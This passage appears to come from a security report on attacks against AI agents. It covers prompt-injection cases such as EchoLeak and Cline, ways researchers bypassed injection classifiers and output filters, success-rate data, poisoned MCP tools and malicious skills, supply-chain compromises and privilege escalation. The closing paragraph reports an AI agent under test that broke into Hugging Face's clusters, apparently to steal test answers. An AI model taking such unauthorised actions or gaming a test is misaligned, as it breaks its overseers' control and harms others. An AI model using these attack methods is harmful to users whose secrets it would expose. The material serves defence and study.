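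The invented firm can't remove the first condition, because its support agent has to read strangers' messages. The third is also hard to remove, since the agent has to reply to customers. The second is easy to limit, because the agent needs only one bucket and the firm can take away its access to the vault and the other 11 buckets. A hostile ticket could still mislead the agent, but it could expose only what is in that one bucket.

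Injected text usually stops affecting an agent when the conversation ends. But if the agent keeps a memory between conversations, an attacker may be able to plant an instruction that the agent recalls weeks later. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, a researcher at the security firm Netskope calls customer service agents "especially vulnerable" because they process so much outside text. So far, researchers have demonstrated the method far more often than attackers have used it.

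### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security built the best-known early attack of this kind in January 2025. It exploited a flaw they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's work mail and files to answer questions.

In one attack on Copilot, an outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, it retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions. It puts confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically fetches the image, which sends the details to the attacker's server. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee only has to use Copilot normally.

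Reddy and Gujral explain how the researchers got past three defences. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email because its text read like a request to the human recipient. A filter that removed outside links from answers missed links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.

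Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published the details on 11 June. The attack worked on a live product, but Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Three days after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also listed exploitation as "none" (GCVE, 2025). Willison noted that researchers had already found similar leaks in a dozen products, though in those the user had to click a link.

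The flaw exposed information but did not let the attacker change anything. It could still have given the attacker access to a cloud account if the employee's mail or files contained a working key.

### The Cline package

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. In February 2026 an intruder, who probably gained access through injected text, published an unauthorised version of its command-line program.

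On 21 December 2025, Cline set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues people file on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run shell commands while handling it. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the job's own permissions let the agent read the code and write on issues, but not change the code.

But the job shared a cache with the nightly job that published new versions of Cline. Pipeline jobs use a cache to store files so they do not have to download them again. An attacker who got the agent to run code could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then add altered ones under the same names. The nightly job would load the altered files while it had access to the credentials for publishing software.

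Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw and tested it in a copy of Cline's repository. His account, *Clinejection*, and Cline's give this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reported the flaw to Cline privately; three later attempts to reach the company also failed |
| 31 January to 3 February | The nightly job failed in a way that suggested somebody had tampered with the cache |
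| 9 February | Khan published his findings; within 30 minutes Cline removed the agent and began replacing credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the site that distributes the program |
| 10 February | An anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working Cline credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline published a clean version, and it revoked the token that day |

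The unauthorised version also installed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant discussed earlier. Cline found no malicious code in it. The Hacker News cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate that users downloaded the unauthorised version roughly 4,000 times. The intruder could as easily have added a program that steals credentials, which would have run on the machines where developers keep their cloud keys.

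The token was stolen, but it is not certain how the theft began. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the issue agent but does not show that this one did. Khan calls it the most obvious path but says the intruder's starting point is unclear. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly". Injection is the most likely explanation because the signs of tampering date from the weeks when any GitHub user could instruct the agent. An unsigned newsletter, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, claims that the intruder found Khan's test before he published it.

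Cline's slow response also mattered. It had more than five weeks' private warning. It then relied on a management page that showed no active tokens, although the stolen token still worked. Cline now tests old credentials to confirm they no longer work.

### Demonstrations on other coding agents

Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University obtained credentials from other pipeline agents, made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, they hid instructions in titles, issues and comments, and the agents posted API keys or access tokens where the researchers could read them. GitHub had limited what its agent could see, scanned the output for secrets and blocked unapproved network connections. The researchers got past all three measures, partly by having the agent send the credentials through an ordinary code upload.

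Levi's *GitLost* describes another demonstration, which exposed private code instead of keys. Noma Labs, a security vendor's research team, filed an issue in a company's public repository and got GitHub's agent to reveal data from the company's private ones. The attacker needed no account at the target company, but the agent had to have access to both kinds of repository.

Coding agents on laptops have the same problem. Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network built a repository with ordinary-looking setup instructions and no malicious code. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) reports that an agent followed the instructions, hit a deliberate error and ran the suggested fix. The fix downloaded the harmful code from the internet and gave the researchers control of a command line with the developer's privileges. At the invented firm,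 this would expose every key saved on the laptop. The attack requires the developer to point the agent at the attacker's repository, whereas a ticket reaches the support agent without any action by staff.

All of these were tests by researchers. They show that the agents had exploitable flaws, but not how many attackers have used such flaws.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Confirmed attacks are much rarer. In 2026, Forever Security, a security firm, found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. Coding agents look for such files by name and treat the contents as guidance. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file contained instructions to install a malicious package and send out session tokens, but the firm stopped the attack before it did any real damage. The researchers suspect a compromised website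 placed the file in the Downloads folder through the browser. In the researchers' tests, the instructions also worked on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

Attackers appear to be preparing for more of these attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for them. Companies sometimes use the technique too. To prevent abuse of its service, Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. It said in December 2026 that it would stop, according to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026). So even text from a well-known supplier can contain instructions that an agent's owner never approved.

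Hostile text can also come from a malicious tool, a route the next section covers.

### How often injections succeed

Developers publish success rates in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests before release. A rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker had. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's comparison on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which gives the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts:

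| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

Anthropic chose to publish a comparison in which its own model did best, though an outside firm designed the test. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

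Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the kind of task as on the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. Attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6 per cent of the time without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. VentureBeat also reports that in a coding test of Opus 4.8, attackers who adapted to the model's responses succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards. The two coding tests may differ too much for a direct comparison.

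Cheaper models may be worse at resisting hidden instructions. Anthropic designed Haiku 5.5 for quick, repetitive work, which could include answering support tickets. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models in coding and computer-use tests but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. A firm that runs its support agent on the cheapest model but judges the risk by the most expensive model's results will underestimate that risk.

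*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the largest independent test, a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 per cent. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models.

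Opus 4.5 did far worse on a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks than in the competition, which counted every submission, including weak ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7 per cent of single attempts on the benchmark succeeded. Khan's test is more worrying than either figure, because his injected issue title worked every time he ran it against Opus 4.5, the model in Cline's configuration. A company can learn little from an average over many attacks about the risk from one attacker who has rehearsed on a copy of its agent.

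### What 1 per cent means over 100 attempts

Anthropic once reported a 1 per cent success rate for attacks on its browser extension and called this a meaningful risk and not a solved problem, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100).

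Real attempts are rarely independent. The next table applies the same calculation to models for which testers published both single-attempt and repeated-attempt rates.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
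| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower in every row. (The 63 per cent for Opus 4.5 matches the worked example only by coincidence, since its single-attempt rate is almost five times as high.)

One reason is that the averages mix easy targets with hard ones. If an attack always works on one task in 100 and never on the other 99, its average success rate is 1 per cent, and 100 attempts on a single randomly chosen task still have only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt instead had an independent 1 per cent chance, that figure would be 63 per cent. Most real cases lie between the two.

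Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which automated attack tools found one trick that worked, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete, and then reworded it thousands of times. A model that resists the trick once will probably resist most of the rewordings.

Other kinds of dependence between attempts help the attacker. Attackers who study each failure improve their next attempt, and a method that works on one target may work on others. In the competition, some strategies succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on several families of models. An attacker who sends one ticket to each of 100 firms, with a 1 per cent chance of success at each, will break into one firm on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

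### Better models or narrower permissions

Some developers expect models and filters to reduce the success rate of injection attacks to a level companies can accept. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that every attack on Opus 5 failed across 129 browser scenarios. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying the rate falls to about zero when the company combines the model's training with injection detectors and a restricted mode in Claude Code. Resistance need not make an agent less useful. In the study of attack tools, researchers trained a small model to check whether each action served the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before.

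These results cover only the attacks that testers thought of or had time to find. In the same study, attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10 per cent of 40 difficult cases. In three of four comparisons, the model trained on a larger collection of successful attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on a smaller collection, probably because the larger collection repeated the same few tricks so many times. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

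Others therefore regard limits on permissions as the only dependable defence. Rizwan concludes that giving a model shell access in a pipeline where it reads strangers' text amounts to giving that access to every GitHub user. Elad Meged of Novee Security, who broke into pipeline agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, found the flaws in the software that decides which commands to approve and where to publish their output. He told Help Net Security in *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that Anthropic fixed each hole he reported, and that he then found another way to recover secrets.

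Permission limits can fail too. Cline's issue agent had few permissions, but the shared cache gave it a path to the publishing credentials. Meged also found that Google's Gemini CLI did not enforce a restriction its operator had set. A limit is dependable only if it covers everything the agent can reach, directly or indirectly, and something other than the agent's own software enforces it. In the invented firm, the cloud account could deny the support agent's request for a secret even if the ticket had caused the model to make it.

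The disagreement depends partly on what a company would lose. If attackers send a firm 1,000 hostile tickets in a year and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of success, the firm should expect about two successes. If the agent can read only its one bucket, the firm might accept that risk and spend its effort on a better model. If the agent can still read the vault, either success could expose all 30 secrets, including the four cloud keys. A person who had to approve each vault request might catch some attempts, but the agent doesn't need to make those requests.

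## Malicious and altered agent tools

In the previous section's attacks, hostile text reached the agent through tools that worked properly. An attacker can also publish a malicious tool, or tamper with someone else's, and wait for companies to connect it to their agents. This gives the attacker a foothold in the agent's setup until someone removes the tool.

### How an agent gets its tools

Some tools come with the agent, and users add the rest. They may install an MCP server from a public package site, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and run it on their own machine. They may also connect to a remote MCP server, which its owner can change without the user installing anything, or add a skill from a registry or a GitHub repository.

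Often nobody checks the tool before it runs. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that developers create 700 to 800 new projects every day, and that PyPI works with outside researchers who scan for malware and report it. Skills began with even less oversight. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports that as of January 2026 no agent vendor kept an official registry of all skills, so developers used community sites that index GitHub. ClawHub, the main registry for OpenClaw, required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. Li and colleagues also report that no marketplace tied a publication to a verified identity.

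Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73 per cent included instructions to run code directly from GitHub without checking that it was intact. The user is often the only reviewer, and may see little more than a name, a short description and a download count.

### The description, the code and the response

ATLAS divides AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) into three layers, based on which part of the tool the attacker altered. Suppose the fictional company gives its support agent a tool that converts currencies.

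- Definition and Instructions (AML.T0110.000) covers the text that tells the model what the tool does. The attacker adds a sentence telling the model to fetch a secret from the vault and include it in each conversion request.
- Implementation (AML.T0110.001) covers the code. The description is accurate and the conversion is correct, but the code also sends the attacker everything it receives.
- Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002) covers what the tool returns. The agent gets the right amount, followed by a fake error message telling it to look up a cloud key and try again.

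| Layer | What a human reviewer sees | Must the model follow the attacker's text? | ATLAS grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Sometimes only part of the text, because the model may receive more than the user interface shows | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Code | A normal description and normal results, unless the reviewer reads the code of the installed version; users usually cannot read a remote server's code | No | Realized |
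| Response | Nothing at installation, because the text appears only when the tool runs, possibly mixed with genuine results | Yes | Feasible |

A model that resists injected instructions is safer against a poisoned description or response, but not against altered code. Similarly, if the support agent's role doesn't allow it to read a secret, the altered description and the fake error message both fail, but the altered code still gets whatever the agent sends it, along with any keys that the code's own process can read.

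MITRE bases its account of poisoned descriptions on work by the security firm Invariant Labs, which demonstrated the attack in April 2025. Its researchers used a remote tool's description to instruct the agent to read files containing credentials on the user's machine and put their contents in one of the tool's inputs. When the tool ran, the credentials went to the researchers' server. The user had approved only the tool, but the agent could also read local files.

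A tool can pass on hostile text without being poisoned itself, as the mail tool did in the email attack on the invented firm. In June 2025 Backslash Security, another security firm, built an MCP server that fetched web pages for Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. The researchers put instructions in a page telling the agent to send out its configuration files, which contained credentials. The server returned the page unchanged, but Cursor asked the user before running the command. MITRE treats this as indirect prompt injection because the server worked as described.

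### Tool shadowing

In tool shadowing, the description of one tool changes how the agent uses another. For example, a currency converter's description might include an instruction to add an extra recipient to every email the agent sends. The firm's mail tool is genuine and its code is unaltered, and the logs show the agent itself choosing the recipient.

The currency converter's description can affect the model even if the agent never calls the converter, as long as the host puts the descriptions of all connected tools in the same context. A reviewer who investigates only the tool that sent the email will find nothing wrong with it, and replacing that tool won't stop the attack. MITRE includes shadowing in the description layer, so it has no separate grade.

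### Later updates and borrowed reputations

Users tend to examine a tool most closely when they first adopt it. In a rug pull (AML.T0109), described earlier, the attacker exploits this by delivering the malicious version as a later update, which can change any layer of the tool. MITRE grades the technique as Realized.

AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111) is a technique attackers use to persuade people to adopt a malicious tool. They may use developer accounts with a real history of legitimate projects, or release harmless versions first to build up downloads and good ratings. Because the history is real, both people and automated checks may accept it as evidence that the tool is safe.

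Li and colleagues report that the people behind ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub, inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones. A high position is valuable because the top 10 per cent of ClawHub's skills received 46.93 per cent of all downloads, according to *After the Party* (2026).

### The Postmark package

Postmark, which sends email for other companies, says its developers had written an MCP server and put the code on GitHub but had not published it on npm. Someone else copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp.

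Koi, the security company that found the attack, reports that the package worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an outside address in the blind-copy field of every email the tool sent. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025.

This attack belongs to the code layer. The agent called the tool to send a message, the recipient got it, and the tool reported success. No hostile text reached the model, so even a model fully resistant to prompt injection would have sent the same emails.

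Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) announced the problem on 26 September, nine days after the release. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation. Deletion prevented new installations, but installed copies kept sending out mail until users removed them.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20 per cent were in active use, and estimated that roughly 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, which it calls a guess. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. If that is the total for all versions, Koi's rate would be right only if nearly all the downloads came in about a week. Downloads also include repeat installations, and none of these accounts names a victim.

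The sources also differ on who was responsible. Koi blames the package's publisher, a software engineer in Paris with a real name and a history of legitimate projects, and notes that the emails went to an address that appeared to belong to another of his projects. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown. If Koi is right, users relied on both the engineer's reputation and that of Postmark, whose name he used without permission. MITRE grades reputation inflation as only Demonstrated, although this case appears to show an attacker using it against real users.

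The copied emails could have given attackers access to other systems, since they might include password resets and keys. If the invented firm's support agent had used this package, limiting the agent's cloud role to one bucket would not have protected its replies to customers.

### Malicious skills in public registries

Researchers have audited skill registries in different ways. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi examined ClawHub. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that the security company Bitdefender examined OpenClaw skills from the first weeks after the platform's release. *SKILLLITE* (2026) gives the result of *Do Not Mention This to the User*, which covers two sites that index GitHub. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) uses safety labels available on ClawHub, while *MalSkills* (2026) uses its own detector and a manual review of what it flagged.

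| Audit | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 skills malicious (12%) |
| Bitdefender | Early OpenClaw skills | About 17% malicious |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 157 of 98,380 skills confirmed malicious (0.16%) |
| *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* | ClawHub | More than 30% labelled suspicious or malicious |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries | 620 skills flagged, 400 confirmed malicious |

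The ClawHavoc campaign accounts for most of the gap between Koi's 12 per cent and the larger study's 0.16 per cent. It published 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found. Of the other 2,522 skills, six were malicious, or about 0.2 per cent. The registries and methods differ, so the close match with the larger study may be chance. But any percentage from these audits depends heavily on whether the sample includes a large campaign.

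The figure of more than 30 per cent is a poor measure of how many skills are malicious. It includes skills labelled only as suspicious, and manual review in *MalSkills* rejected 220 of 620 flagged skills. Many harmless skills install software from the internet or use a credential to reach a remote service, which scanners can flag as risky. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) separately counts the skills that a detector flagged, those that reviewers confirmed, and those that researchers could exploit. Most audits in the table stop at flagged or confirmed skills.

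ClawHavoc grew after Koi announced it on 1 February 2026. By 5 February another security team had attributed at least 1,184 skills to 12 publisher accounts, one of which had published 677. The extra software that the skills supposedly needed was a macOS or Windows program that stole model provider keys, SSH keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. If a developer installed it on a work laptop, any cloud keys saved there could also have been stolen.

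Much of the campaign may not count as tool poisoning. MITRE notes that a package that only delivers ordinary malware may be better classified as a malicious package, and the fake software requirement fits that category. However, Li and colleagues report that the skills also directed agents to find credentials in predictable places and send them out, which fits tool poisoning at the description layer. An analyst might need both labels for one skill.

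Other skills depend more on the agent itself. *MalSkillBench* (2026) studied 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and noted that attackers can present theft as part of the user's task, for example by describing collecting credentials as setting up a login. After a skill called project-init was activated once, every later session of the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

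Registries have added scanners, but these miss many malicious skills. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that claimed to check for them. The number of malicious listings also doesn't show how many people they affected. In a January 2026 test, a security researcher published a poisoned skill that only warned its users, and 16 people downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours.

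### Flaws in honest MCP servers

An MCP server can also be dangerous because its developer made a mistake. In a taint-style flaw, for example, the server passes text from outside to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, without checking it properly.

Several studies count such flaws, but they don't establish what share of all MCP servers has one. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes 24 validated flaws, 14 of critical severity and seven of high severity. People are probably more likely to report severe flaws, so this set is weak evidence about the average server.

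*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 53 flaws in 45 servers. The study also drew on 100 server projects from GitHub, but many of the flaws came from a separate search of a public vulnerability database, so these figures do not mean that 45 per cent of the projects had flaws.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) describes four scans of internet-facing servers in July 2026. The researchers confirmed about 640 active servers and fully tested 414, while Censys had estimated in May that more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints existed worldwide. The number of active servers fell by 41.6 per cent in the 72 hours between the third and fourth scans. The results can therefore change within days, and they exclude servers that run only on a user's machine.

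### The claim that MCP makes attacks easier

Maloyan and Namiot tested whether MCP itself increases the risk. They ran 847 attack scenarios on three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) with five MCP servers. For comparison, they gave the models the same functions through direct calls without MCP, using the same hostile text and prompting.

| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Difference in percentage points |
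|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in content a server supplies | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| One server influencing the use of another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

Maloyan and Namiot write in their summary that MCP raises attack success by 23 to 41 per cent. These are percentage-point differences, and the range omits the smallest of the three. In relative terms, the overall success rate doubled. In a separate comparison with earlier benchmarks, they found an increase of only 7 to 15 points, and they do not reconcile the two ranges.

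The largest difference probably arises because all the servers share one context. Attacks through one compromised server succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time when it was the agent's only server and 78.3 per cent of the time when the agent had five. Completely separating the servers cut the success rate of cross-server attacks to 8.7 per cent, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 94.2 to 61.8 per cent.

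MCP's sampling feature lets a server request text from the host's model. The server can label its request as coming from the user, and the three host applications that Maloyan and Namiot examined displayed such requests no differently from the user's own. Attacks through sampling succeeded 67.2 per cent of the time. Direct calls have no equivalent feature, so there is no comparison figure.

The experiment is good evidence that mixing tools from different sources in one context creates a risk. Its percentages are out of date, though, because the models date from 2024 and newer ones resist injected text much better. Maloyan and Namiot also analysed the protocol as it stood in December 2024, and its specification has changed since. They acknowledge that five servers may not represent companies that use dozens. They wrote the MCP versions of the benchmark tools themselves, so their implementation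 could explain some of the difference.

Attacks that used manipulated responses succeeded about half the time in a controlled test, so MITRE's grade of Feasible may understate the evidence for them.

### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the open-source model gateway mentioned earlier, on PyPI. LiteLLM's developers used the Trivy security scanner when building their software. Attackers had compromised Trivy five days earlier, in the same campaign in which they stole the European Commission's AWS key, and PyPI traces the theft of LiteLLM's publishing token to the Trivy compromise. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links both incidents to TeamPCP and reports that the campaign reached another package, telnyx, on 27 March.

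According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and secrets in environment variables, then sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, found that version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran automatically, so it could steal data even if no one used the gateway.

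LiteLLM's developers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when it blocked downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI controls the site and received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's advice also covers anyone who installed the package up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the attack began.

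Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were not pinned to a fixed version, so they fetched the newest one. Some of those users had LiteLLM only because an agent framework or MCP server they used had installed it. The official container image used fixed versions and was unaffected.

PyPI recommends that developers set their installers to ignore packages released in the last few days. A three-day delay would have blocked both LiteLLM versions, but not the Postmark update, which went undetected for longer. The delay can also hold back security fixes.

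The LiteLLM attack is an ordinary software supply-chain attack on AI tooling. It is not tool poisoning as ATLAS defines it, because LiteLLM is a gateway rather than a tool that agents call, and the attackers used its package to deliver a conventional credential stealer. The malware worked without an agent or a model, so checking tool descriptions would not have found it. The closest entries are AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) in ATLAS and Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) in ATT&CK.

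An otherwise ordinary supply-chain attack can depend on an AI model to carry out the damage. In July 2025, an attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add code to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon's coding assistant, and Amazon released the altered extension four days later. The code was meant to start an agent on the developer's machine, with every tool approved in advance, and tell it to delete files and cloud resources. The agent would have used any AWS credentials saved on the machine, so the attacker didn't need to steal a cloud key. AWS said a syntax error stopped the code from running.

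## From first access to privileged access

A leaked key or a malicious tool often gives an attacker less access than they want. The first credential may open only a single bucket, or only allow its holder to run models. In the five-minute theft from Azure Key Vault, the leaked secret could already read the vault, so the attacker didn't need to escalate. In other cases, the attacker had to use the first credential to gain more access. In a cloud account, that usually means reading stored secrets, taking on another role, using a machine's credentials, or getting a program with more privileges to act for them.

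### Secrets, roles and machines

An attacker who controls an identity with permission to read stored secrets does not need a software flaw to obtain them. Secrets are often stored outside the vault meant for them. In a case the security firm Sygnia investigated in 2026, an intruder found API keys in application databases and plain-text secrets in storage buckets, as well as the contents of two AWS services designed to hold secrets and settings. An agent without access to the vault may therefore still be able to read a key in a bucket, and the company using the agent may not know the key is there.

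Taking on a role works differently, because the attacker asks the cloud platform for a new credential. Each AWS role has a trust policy that specifies who may use it. An identity the policy allows can request the role and receive temporary credentials with the role's permissions. If that role can take on another one, the attacker can use those credentials to request the next role.

Roles can also connect separate accounts. The account in the Sysdig case belonged to a larger organisation, and according to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, the attacker tried to enter the organisation's other accounts by guessing at a default role. Many companies leave such roles in place so that administrators can manage all the accounts from one.

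Any program that runs on a machine can use that machine's credentials. Suppose a firm's coding agent is only allowed to read code and run tests, but the build machine it runs on has a role that can publish software. Since the agent can run commands, an attacker who controls it can request the machine's temporary credentials and use them to publish software. The firm never gave the agent permission to publish, so a review of the agent's settings would not show this access.

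### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 article about a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could choose the file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named a file in that directory that held billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the compiler overwrote the records.

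The support agent in the ticket attack described earlier is a confused deputy. An agent is easier to misuse than Hardy's compiler. The compiler accepted a file name in one fixed place, but an agent may act on a request in any wording, in any text it reads.

One agent can misuse another in the same way. Suppose the invented firm limits the support agent to its one bucket but lets it file bug reports for the coding agent. An attacker opens a ticket about a fault and asks for the diagnosis to include the build settings. The support agent cannot see those settings, so it files a bug report asking for them. The coding agent treats the report as an internal request and replies with the settings, including any keys in them, and the support agent sends the reply to the attacker. Both agents stay within their permissions, and each log shows an ordinary action.

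The attacker Sysdig observed gained administrator rights by replacing a cloud function's code, rather than by getting the existing code to misuse its permissions. Checking more carefully whom a program is acting for would prevent the attack through the bug report, but only limiting who may edit the function would have prevented this one.

### Calculating an agent's reach

A credential's reach is what it permits, plus what is permitted by every credential it can read, repeated until nothing new appears. To write this formally, let P(c) be the set of resources that credential c permits its holder to use:

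- R₀(c) = P(c)
- Rₙ₊₁(c) = Rₙ(c), together with P(k) for every credential k that a holder of Rₙ(c) can read

This set eventually stops growing, because a company has a finite number of resources. The final set is the reach R(c). If an agent's tools t₁ to tₘ use credentials c₁ to cₘ, the agent's reach is the union R(c₁) ∪ … ∪ R(cₘ), so a resource that several tools can get to counts once.

For the role of the invented firm's support agent, the calculation takes two rounds.

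| Round | What the attacker can newly use | New resources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 buckets and 30 secrets | 42 | 42 |
| 1 | Ten resources for each of the four cloud keys | 40 | 82 |
| 2 | Nothing, because none of the 40 holds another credential | 0 | 82 |

The agent needs one bucket, so 81 of the 82 resources are of use only to an attacker.

The total is correct only if the 40 resources in round 1 are all different from each other and from the first 42, and none of them contains another credential. If two of the keys opened the same ten resources, the total would be 72. If one of the 40 were a second vault, the calculation would continue with its contents.

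The count of 82 also covers only what the agent's cloud role can reach. The agent's mail and ticket tools add the mailbox, the ticket system and anything customers have pasted into their messages. The other 26 secrets may be passwords for databases or outside services. The table counts each secret as one item, even though such a password would give access to another system.

"Can read" has to include every way of obtaining a credential, including taking on a role, using the credentials of the machine on which the agent runs, and rewriting a function that runs as an administrator. In the Sysdig case, a calculation for the leaked key that covered only stored secrets would have missed the route the attacker used.

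Combining credentials from several tools can also give an attacker more access than the tools provide separately. A stolen refresh token is usually useless without the application's client secret, so if one tool can read the token and another the secret, neither tool alone gives access to the mailbox, but the two together can. It is safer to pool everything the tools can read and then work out what the pool gives access to.

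A count gives a bucket of logos the same weight as a bucket of customer records. It also doesn't reflect that a single key with permission to change other permissions is more useful to an attacker than everything else counted. The count is still useful for comparing two versions of the same agent, as the next section does with the agent before and after the firm limits its permissions.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

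Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that users upload. In July 2026 an intruder used access to one of its data-processing programs to gain control of several clusters, groups of machines that run its services. The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, and it was apparently trying to steal the answers to the test.

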